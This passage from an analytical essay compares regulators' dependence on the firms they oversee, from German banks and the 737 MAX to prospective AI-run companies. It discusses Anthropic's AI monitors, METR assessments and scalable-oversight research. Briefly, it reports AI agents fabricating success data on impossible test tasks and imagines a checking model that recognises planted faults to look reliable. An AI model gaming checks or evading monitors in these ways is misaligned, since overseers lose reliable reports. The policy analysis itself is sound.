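Germany phased in the system, which made it possible to test the banks' estimates. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, often after waiting for more data. For several years, a bank's estimates of the chance of default therefore affected the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others, although it made estimates for both.

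Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two such banks, with one loan already under the new system and the other not yet moved to it. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. At the typical level of risk, this reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

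The estimates were also 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates, according to an earlier version of the study that Behn and colleagues published through the European Central Bank. In what the researchers call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%, from about €46 billion to about €80 billion.

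The financial crisis doesn't explain all of these findings, though it might explain why defaults exceeded the estimates. The same banks' estimates for loans outside the new system didn't have the same bias. The gap appeared in every year to 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The underestimates were largest where a bank had most to gain, for example at banks short of capital and for safer borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saves the most.

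It is less clear that anybody lied. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate didn't change significantly. The bias was worst for loans made after the reform. Estimates for loans made in the year after it fell short of actual defaults in 2010 by about a percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For instance, a loan officer may not record a worrying rumour about a borrower if the bank would then have to hold more capital.

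Incentives explain why the banks' errors all went in one direction. The errors mattered because the law based capital requirements on the banks' own estimates, and the underestimates were larger under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. Supervisors' limited expertise and heavy workloads help to explain why they approved the models. A supervisor with several hundred models to certify can check whether each one follows accepted methods, but would struggle to notice that a bank had left out soft information it never wrote down.

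The supervisors didn't depend entirely on the banks' tools, however. The loan data came from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, so public officials had the data to compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower without knowing how either model worked. That comparison wouldn't have shown which of a hundred models was wrong, and the comparison with actual defaults took years. But it could have shown supervisors that the estimates were too low on average, and by roughly how much.

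The study didn't assess whether the reform did more harm than good. Banks under the new system increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, which may have benefited borrowers, but they were also the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, went further than the bank supervisors and let a manufacturer's employees do part of its job. US law has long allowed the FAA to delegate inspections and approvals to people outside the agency. From 2009, Boeing had a unit that chose employees to act for the FAA, whom Boeing still paid and managed. About 45 FAA staff oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 people.

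Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor set off a system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. During development, the company extended the system to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail's control surface about four times as far.

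An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA depended on Boeing mainly for information. It employed people who understood flight controls, but they had an incomplete picture of the system.

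The final report of the House transportation committee's Democratic majority, published in September 2020, put more weight on incentives. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised one customer a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training was needed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded reported undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them.

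A larger or better-paid FAA might also have missed the problem, since a company can deliberately hide a problem from expert regulators too. But delegation made hiding it easier, because the employees who would have noticed the change to the system worked for the company that had made it. The FAA had also given up many of the routine reviews in which its own engineers might have asked about the change.

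Other parts of the record have nothing to do with a lack of knowledge. The House report describes FAA managers siding with Boeing over FAA specialists who objected to how the company had protected the aircraft's rudder cables. After the first crash, the FAA had enough information and the tools to analyse it. It estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came four months after the first.

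How much delegation itself is to blame remains disputed. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and needed only improvement. The international panel similarly held that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays closely enough involved. Congress kept delegation in its reform of December 2020, but gave the FAA a say in which of a manufacturer's employees act for it and made it illegal for the manufacturer to put undue pressure on them. These changes address incentives and law more directly than they address expertise.

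### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the country's largest banks before the 2008 crisis. It doesn't rely on Congress for annual funding, and it isn't bound by the government's ordinary pay scale. In 2004, its president was the best-paid financial regulator in the country. If low pay and political pressure were the main reasons regulators give way to firms, the New York Fed should have been among the last to do so.

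In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why its supervisors hadn't done more before the crisis. Beim interviewed staff and reported that August that many of them thought supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and followed them up less forcefully. Examiners were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and the habit of seeking agreement on every finding weakened what they told the banks. One employee told Beim he had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

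Much of this isn't strictly dependence, because an examiner who has found a problem and keeps quiet about it doesn't need the bank to interpret it for her. Her incentives come from inside the agency, where objecting may damage her career and agreeing will not. Beim's findings are closer to Kwak's cultural capture, and to the delays at Silicon Valley Bank over a decade later, than to the FAA's ignorance of MCAS.

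A culture of deference can turn into dependence. An examiner who needs a bank's staff to answer her questions every day has a reason to stay on good terms with them. If she stops asking questions that might cause an argument, she learns less and needs more help the next year to understand what the bank is doing. Agreement within the agency can also limit what she learns, because a colleague who could have explained a problem may never hear about it. Regulators in Hakenes and Schnabel's model pretend to understand in order to protect their reputations, and Beim's interviews suggest that some people also had a reason to hide what they did understand.

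As part of his remedy, Beim still urged the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who would speak up, even if they were disruptive, and to encourage them to do so. The best-known such examiner was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her when she refused, seven months after she started. The New York Fed said that it dismissed her for poor performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right. In 2014, secret recordings she had made of meetings became public. In some of them, colleagues discuss how to raise concerns about a Goldman deal without upsetting the bank.

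Beim's report records what employees believed after a disaster, and those who had stayed silent may have preferred to blame the culture. It has no comparison group, so it can't show that the New York Fed was more deferential than regulators with less money. It also doesn't rule out pay as one cause. The New York Fed's salaries were high for a public body, but its examiners dealt every day with bankers who earned several times as much, and Kwak gives status as one reason for deference.

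The law had also left the New York Fed less independent of the banks it supervised than of Congress. Banks in its district elected two-thirds of its board, including three directors who represented the banks, and until 2010 those three helped choose its president.

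## The argument that AI-run firms would make their overseers dependent

People ran Boeing and the banks that the New York Fed supervised, and an examiner could find the person who had made a decision and ask why. In an AI-run organization, AI systems make or carry out most operating decisions, whatever the formal role of its human officers, so there may be no such person to ask. Nobody has yet observed a fully AI-run firm. The claim that such a firm would make its overseers dependent is therefore a prediction, and it rests on four premises:

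1. The work of an AI-run organization would outrun what its human overseers can follow.
2. The overseers could not close this gap by hiring more people or paying them more.
3. Effective oversight needs the understanding that the overseers lack, so they would have to get it from the organization they oversee.
4. Formal insulation affects an overseer's motives and not its knowledge.

Together, the four premises would imply that the overseer of an AI-run organization is dependent on it, however well the law protects the overseer from pressure. The conclusion needs all four, and premise 3 depends on whether an overseer has to understand a firm as well as the firm understands itself.

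### Where the premises come from

Different writers have argued for parts of this. Premise 4 and the conclusion about insulation are a reconstruction, as is the arrangement into steps.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, come closest to premise 1. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover, as AI systems gradually replace human work and judgement. Firms that kept strict human oversight would lose business to firms that handed over control, so competition would push all of them to hand it over. Kulveit and colleagues expect the resulting AI labour to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee".

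They also make a claim close to premise 3 in a passage about governments that use AI for their own administration. Officials might be unable to review the systems' decisions without help from more AI, and oversight boards might continue to exist without real control. But a government department that runs on AI differs from a regulator facing a private firm, and the passage doesn't cover fixed terms or separate funding. The whole account also relies on reasoning about incentives, with few measurements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption the scenarios share.

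Research on capture in AI governance focuses more on present-day lobbying. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry might gain too much influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and nine mentioned companies' management of information, which is close to premise 3. But Wei and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, more technical expertise in government, which would make little sense if premise 2 were already true.

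### How much of the work AI does at Anthropic

The most detailed figures on AI doing a company's internal work come from an index Anthropic published in September 2026, which covers the research and development of new models. According to Globaia, a group that charts trends in AI, Anthropic divided this work into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of it was done by Claude, its AI model. The scale runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person makes a high-level request, Claude does most of the task, and a person approves the result.

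Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. It did more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above, where it at least handles large parts of a task under close direction. It did none at level 5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as an AI system identifying a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying the solution without anyone's involvement.

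Anthropic was reporting on itself, and it used Claude to produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. When staff rated the same tasks, they agreed with Claude exactly 59% of the time and within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members agreed exactly with each other only 35% of the time. Claude seems to be a reasonable rater compared with staff, but the scale is imprecise, and an error of one level can move a task into or out of the 26%. The rise since March is more reliable than any single month's figure, if Claude rated tasks the same way throughout.

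The company also had interests at stake. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a product that helps to build its successor. But a high figure also invites regulation, so it isn't obvious whether any bias would raise or lower the figure.

People still make the decisions that a regulator would probably ask about first. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the scale, published its best-guess ratings of 62 tasks at leading AI companies. It rated writing code and launching training runs as led by AI, but it put choosing what to work on, dividing up computing power and deciding what to release at level 1, where AI helps people think and people decide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, similarly reports that Claude can match skilled people at carrying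 out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. AI agents may already make most of the small decisions in Anthropic's research, but a company whose officers decide what to build and release isn't AI-run in any useful sense.

Other evidence from inside Anthropic is weaker. Staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but people are poor judges of their own productivity gains. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already made this criticism of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted even a fourfold gain from an earlier model, arguing that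 such a gain should have sped up the company's overall progress much more than Anthropic said it had.

### Too large, too fast or too complex

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why people might be unable to follow AI labour, and these create very different problems for an overseer.

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. If people spent ten seconds checking each one, the company would need about 17,000 full-time reviewers. It uses AI monitors instead. One monitor checks every action before it happens. It blocked about one in 47,000 that month, or roughly 21,000, and people then reviewed those. Another reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*. The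 Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code has also become a bottleneck at the company.

Even so, an overseer should be able to check a large firm without reviewing every decision, just as auditors don't need to read every invoice. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example, whether the firm made a million decisions or a billion. But to have the same chance of catching a fault that affects one decision in 100 million, an overseer would need a sample of 300 million. A fault that arises from many agents working together might not be visible in any single decision. To find either kind of fault, an overseer has to know where to look, like the bank examiner choosing loan files.

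Speed is a problem because findings go out of date. Anthropic finished training about two more models while METR was assessing its research from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. At that rate, an annual inspection would have to cover as much change as two did earlier. The estimate is rough. METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and one version of the analysis that included other companies' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But a regulator with the power to delay a release can make the firm wait, so speed prevents it from keeping up only if it lacks this power or politicians won't let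 it be slow.

Complexity is the most serious of the three. A lending system might refuse an applicant based on thousands of facts, combined in a way that nobody can put into words. Even an overseer with every record and unlimited time might not know whether the refusal was reasonable.

Replacing people with AI doesn't always make a firm harder to follow, though, because an AI system is in some ways easier to examine than a person. An overseer could give a lending system 10,000 invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age and count how many decisions change, which would be impractical with a loan officer. Such tests cover only the possibilities that the overseer thinks of. An AI-run firm could also keep a record of everything its systems did, whereas a bank's files leave out most of what its loan officers said to borrowers.

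METR's own work is some evidence against a strong version of premise 1. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people reached a view about the pace of research at one of the world's leading AI companies, using about fifteen interviews and unusual access to internal data. But the team could question the people in charge, and the people in charge of an AI-run firm would know less. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person there would be responsible for the work of at least 100, so fifteen interviews would reveal much less about how that work was done.

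### Scarce people and missing knowledge

Premise 2 combines two problems, one where too few people have the relevant knowledge and one where nobody has it. Higher pay can ease the shortage, but if nobody understands why an AI system makes its decisions, a regulator can't hire someone who does at any salary.

The AI Office's hiring problems are mostly due to a shortage of experts, but some of the knowledge overseers need is missing altogether. METR reported that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to put it together. A regulator couldn't have solved this by hiring someone from Anthropic, because apparently no one there knew the answer.

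Money can also pay for research or training, but both take time. Suppose a specialist needs 12 months to learn how a type of system works, and the systems change so quickly that her knowledge is out of date 18 months after she begins, leaving six months in which she is useful. If the pace of change doubles, her knowledge is out of date after nine months, before she has finished learning. She might learn faster with AI's help, but a regulator that relied only on training would struggle to keep up.

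Kulveit and colleagues add two reasons to expect the problem to grow. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. People and firms may also stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that AI raised questions about how they would maintain their technical expertise. If engineers at AI companies do lose these skills, regulators will lose their best source of recruits, because the people they hire from those companies will have spent years approving an AI system's work without doing any of it themselves.

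### Access to models and computing power

A regulator with excellent staff can also fall behind because the firm has better tools. The capability gap is the wider difference in what the two organizations can do, counting their AI systems, computing power and data as well as their staff.

AI companies use models that they haven't released, so outsiders who see only the public ones can misjudge the companies' progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that its progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. That view no longer fits the data when the internal models are included.

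Access to documents matters as well. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An equally expert evaluator with only the public version would have had less reason to suspect the models had crossed it.

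Most outsiders depend on AI companies for information. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

Computing power is the most expensive part of the gap. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, the law professor who worried about the supply of auditors, warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with enough computing power can do the research that holds AI companies to account. Tokens are the units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. If running one agent costs $10 an hour (an invented figure), the $400,000 of credits that METR used to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents would pay for 30,000 agents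 for 80 minutes. An investigator can check a company's work without repeating all of it, but one who can afford only a few tests has to choose them well.

An overseer can respond by using the same systems. It can buy access to a released model or run an open model, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. These gaps are small, but outsiders can only measure models they can test, so open models are probably further behind companies' internal models.

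Companies can also grant access to those internal models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Such access does more to close the capability gap than a pay rise would. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies provide the access and the tokens, and they could stop. A legal right to access, like the AI Office's, is more secure. Even with access, an overseer needs enough computing power to use the models and some reason to trust a model that belongs to the firm it is checking.

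So premise 2 is right that pay alone may not be enough, but a government can also offer other things or impose requirements. The premise is most convincing for knowledge that nobody has yet and least convincing for access, which a legislature can require.

### What insulation can buy

Fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules fit premise 4 fairly well, since neither would have helped the novice loan examiner recognize a bad loan. But secure funding also pays for expertise, as it does at the banking regulators that can raise salaries without asking Congress. An agency with its own income could buy computing power, or keep a research team running in years when politicians lose interest.

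Most forms of insulation have some effect on knowledge, though not always a good one:

| Protection | Effect on motives | Effect on knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Officials can disagree with the government and keep their jobs | They have time to learn |
| Separate funding | The agency has less fear of budget cuts | It can pay for specialists and computing power |
| Conflict-of-interest limits | Staff have less reason to favour a firm | The agency may have to turn away people with experience |
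| Rotation | Staff have less time to grow close to a firm | They take what they know about it with them |

This is a strong objection to premise 4 as it stands. A defender of the premise could cite the New York Fed, which, on Beim's account, deferred to banks despite having secure funding and good salaries. But that example shows only that money doesn't guarantee good supervision, not that insulation has no effect on what an agency knows.

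The premise is defensible in a narrower form, which depends on premise 2: insulation improves an overseer's knowledge only as far as more money and time can. If better pay and more computing power could close the gap, a well-insulated overseer could close it, and the argument fails. If the overseer lacks knowledge that nobody has, or access that only the firm can give, secure funding won't help much. The conclusion that an overseer would be dependent "however well insulated" can therefore hold only where the overseer lacks something that money can't buy.

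### Two agencies and one lender

Suppose an AI-run lender's systems underestimate how many borrowers will default. The officials who oversee it serve ten-year terms. A levy that no politician controls funds their agency, and its staff are barred from ever working for a lender. But neither the officials nor anyone they could hire understands the lender's systems. No one threatens or bribes them, but when the lender sends a long explanation of why its estimates are sound, they can't tell whether it is correct.

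They can accept it or refuse to approve any lending they don't understand. Insulation makes it easier to refuse, because no one can punish them for the complaints that follow. Premise 4 doesn't account for this benefit. But they still can't judge the estimates without the lender's help, so they are dependent even if they refuse.

Agency B's officials understand the systems, have their own copies and soon find the error. But a minister can dismiss them at a week's notice, and half of them hope to work for the lender, so they may well keep quiet. Agency B isn't dependent, because it can reach a judgement on its own, but the public may be no better off than under Agency A.

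Invented probabilities show how the two problems interact.

| | Finds the error | Acts if it finds it | Finds it and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Agency A with complete protection | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Agency A with more expertise | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Agency B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Agency B with more protection | 90% | 60% | 54% |

More protection would do almost nothing for Agency A but would greatly help Agency B. Agency B also has a finding in its files that a new minister, a court or a journalist might discover, while Agency A has none. The table is too simple in treating expertise and protection as separate, because officials who fear dismissal may avoid looking for problems, and officials who can prove what they found are harder to ignore.

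Like Agency B, METR has expertise but no legal powers and no guaranteed access. Its agreement allowed Anthropic to redact anything that wasn't public, and allowed METR to disclose whether the company had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

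Weeks before Anthropic planned to sell its shares, METR also published its view that the company's models might have crossed the early-warning threshold. An expert overseer can evidently publish an unwelcome finding without formal insulation. It is too early to know whether METR will lose any access as a result, because Anthropic had agreed before the assessment came out to let six METR staff work inside the company.

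## Whether an overseer must match the firm's expertise

Premise 3 of the argument about AI-run firms is that effective oversight requires understanding that the overseer can get only from the firm. If this means an overseer must know as much as the firm, it is false for firms run by people. Bank examiners have never known a loan book as well as the officers who built it, and researchers found the bias in German banks' default estimates without examining any of the banks' models.

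An overseer might need much less knowledge than the firm has but still more than it can get, and this weaker version of the premise is harder to dismiss. Whether it does depends on what it can use in place of knowledge. Governments and researchers have tried or proposed at least five substitutes, each of which reduces the overseer's dependence on the firm for some things (information, tools or interpretation) more than for others.

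### Simple rules

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made the best-known case for simple rules in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. He thought bank regulators had chosen complex rules instead. The first Basel agreement on bank capital was 30 pages long, and the third was 616.

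He wanted regulators to rely more on the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total assets, with no adjustment for risk. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $4 billion in capital. If its models give the assets an average risk weight of 20%, they count as only $20 billion, and its risk-weighted ratio is a comfortable 20%. If the bank revises its models and the average weight falls to 16%, the ratio rises to 25%, although nothing else about the bank has changed. The leverage ratio stays at 4%, and a 4% loss on the assets would still wipe out the capital.

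Haldane and Madouros compared about 100 of the world's largest banks using data from the end of 2006. The leverage ratio was much better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing banks that later failed or needed rescue from those that survived. Their explanation was that complex models estimate thousands of quantities from a short history with few crises, so the extra detail can make predictions worse.

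The comparison may make the leverage ratio look better than it is, because banks had less reason to manipulate it in the many countries that didn't regulate it before the crisis. Lehman Brothers, whose investors did watch its leverage, moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter in 2008 through sales that it reversed days later. The rule also requires the same capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan, so a bank at its limit has a reason to sell the bond and make the loan. The third Basel agreement therefore kept the risk weights and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3%.

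A supervisor can use a leverage ratio without relying on the bank's models or its explanation of what they mean, but she still depends on the bank's books. Accounting rules let Silicon Valley Bank leave most of its bond losses out of its reported capital, so its leverage ratio looked healthy shortly before it failed.

The EU's AI Act contains a similarly simple rule. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. An official can apply this threshold without knowing how the model works. But the developer does the counting, and as training methods improve, a model below the threshold may be as capable as an older one above it.

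### Making the firm prove its case

A regulator can also require the firm to show that its product is safe before selling it. The firm then pays for the research, and the regulator can refuse approval without proving harm.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more. The company had to satisfy her that the drug was safe, so she could hold up the application without knowing that it caused severe birth defects, which doctors abroad established only in late 1961. But she did need to recognize weak evidence, and she had a medical degree and a doctorate in pharmacology. A less qualified reviewer might have let the application through, since the law at the time allowed a drug onto the market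 after 60 days unless the agency objected. Congress ended that default in 1962 and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

A firm that produces the evidence can also select it. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing a trial by luck. A company that ran ten trials and submitted only the best would have about a 40% chance of passing. A regulator can largely prevent this by making companies register trials before they start. To do so, it needs to understand how evidence can be misleading, but it doesn't need special knowledge of the drug.

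In other industries the proof takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases can fail badly when nobody reads them critically. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, not long after its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the company had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, and that both the Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser had accepted the work. Everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years.

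AI companies have begun to write documents of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed little risk of sabotage, and asked METR to review the argument. METR received the full report and written answers to its questions, interviewed key employees, and saw a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. The critique was especially useful to an outsider because people who knew the systems well had already looked for weaknesses in the argument.

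Still, AI evaluators have much less to judge by than drug reviewers. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on those tests.

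A firm that bears the burden of proof has a reason to hand over information and build tools to analyse it, but the overseer must still interpret the results.

### Checking answers instead of producing them

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A person might have to try 24 divisions to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633, but she can check the answer, 89 × 97, with one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. Nobody has published a way to factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time, but a laptop can check the factors almost instantly. The checker doesn't need to know anything about how the other party found them.

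The expertise gap matters because some of the things a regulator wants to know are hard to check. A claim that a product is safe is usually a claim that something will not happen in any of a huge number of situations. Confirming that software has no hidden flaw, for example, can be harder than writing it. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to tamper with a compiler, the program that translates the code people write into machine instructions, so that it secretly added a way to break into other programs. An inspector could read every line of those programs' code, and of the compiler's own code, and find nothing wrong.

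An easy check can also measure the wrong thing. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some tasks in OpenAI's July 2026 security test were unintentionally impossible, but the agents worked out how to generate the data meant to prove success. Anyone who checked only that data would have concluded that the agents had completed the tasks.

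Many regulatory questions fall between these extremes. A supervisor without her own model can check a bank's default estimates by waiting to see who defaults, but she gets the answer years after approving the bank's capital. Easy, fast checks remove most of an overseer's dependence on the firm for tools and interpretation. The overseer still needs genuine, complete results and enough understanding to choose the right test.

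### AI tools for overseers

If a firm's AI systems do more than people can follow, an overseer could use its own AI systems to supervise them. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems "scalable oversight", which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

One such procedure is debate, in which two strong models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested it with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Software checked that the debaters' quotations came from the story. An overseer would need a similar guarantee that the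 records quoted to it were genuine.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate helped less consistently when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. The evidence that debate can make up for missing information is therefore better than the evidence that it can make up for missing skill. The paper also tested judges who heard from only one AI adviser, randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, and debate gave better results than this on every task. A regulator who hears only from the firm's experts is in much the same position as the judges with one adviser.

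*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses the size of the gap more directly. It rates AI systems on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, where a player rated 100 points below her opponent can expect to score 36%, one 200 points below 24%, and one 400 points below 9%. For four games, the paper estimates how the ability to oversee, or to escape oversight, changes with general ability. It then calculates how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger.

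| Game | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, finding a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures already include help from intermediate systems. In the paper's "nested" arrangement, a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Success rates fall further when the system under oversight is even stronger. *The Oversight Game* (2025) similarly cites a 2024 study as finding that weak judges work in some conditions but fail when the capability gap is too large.

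The games are artificial, so their percentages aren't estimates of how often a real regulator would succeed. For example, a regulator can look more than once, and if each look had an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, ten looks would find it 65% of the time. But ten runs of the same tool are likely to miss the same flaws, as are ten novice examiners with the same training. The large differences between games are more informative than any one figure, because they suggest the same gap in ability matters much more for some oversight tasks than for others.

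An overseer may also have to get its tool from the firm it oversees, because the firm's newest model may be the best available. It then relies less on the firm's staff to explain the firm's records and more on the firm's software. The model could make the same mistakes as the systems it examines, or be biased in their favour. The overseer can measure ordinary mistakes by planting known faults. If the tool finds 17 of 20, it probably misses about 15% of faults of that kind. This test wouldn't expose a model that could detect which faults were planted and performed well only on those. The overseer could also check the results with a rival company's model or an open one, though that model might be weaker.

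### Licensed private regulators and auditors

A government can also use the expertise of private organizations. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and the private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve them. These regulators could pay market salaries, and the government would only have to judge their results.

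A government can judge private regulators by their results more easily where those results are frequent and visible. It can count car accidents, but it can't wait for a few AI catastrophes to learn which regulator was too lenient. Companies might also choose the regulator with the weakest requirements. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

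There is good experimental evidence that changing auditors' incentives can make their reports more truthful, even when their expertise stays the same. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

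Repeat measurements work for a chimney because a second technician can take the same reading. They would work less well for judgements about an AI model, where two competent evaluators may disagree. The reform also needs enough auditors to assign, and AI evaluation already has too few.

A private regulator or auditor can end the government's dependence on the firm for interpretation and sometimes for tools. The government then depends on the private regulator or auditor instead, which is an improvement only if that body doesn't depend on the firm.

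### Evaluators inside AI companies

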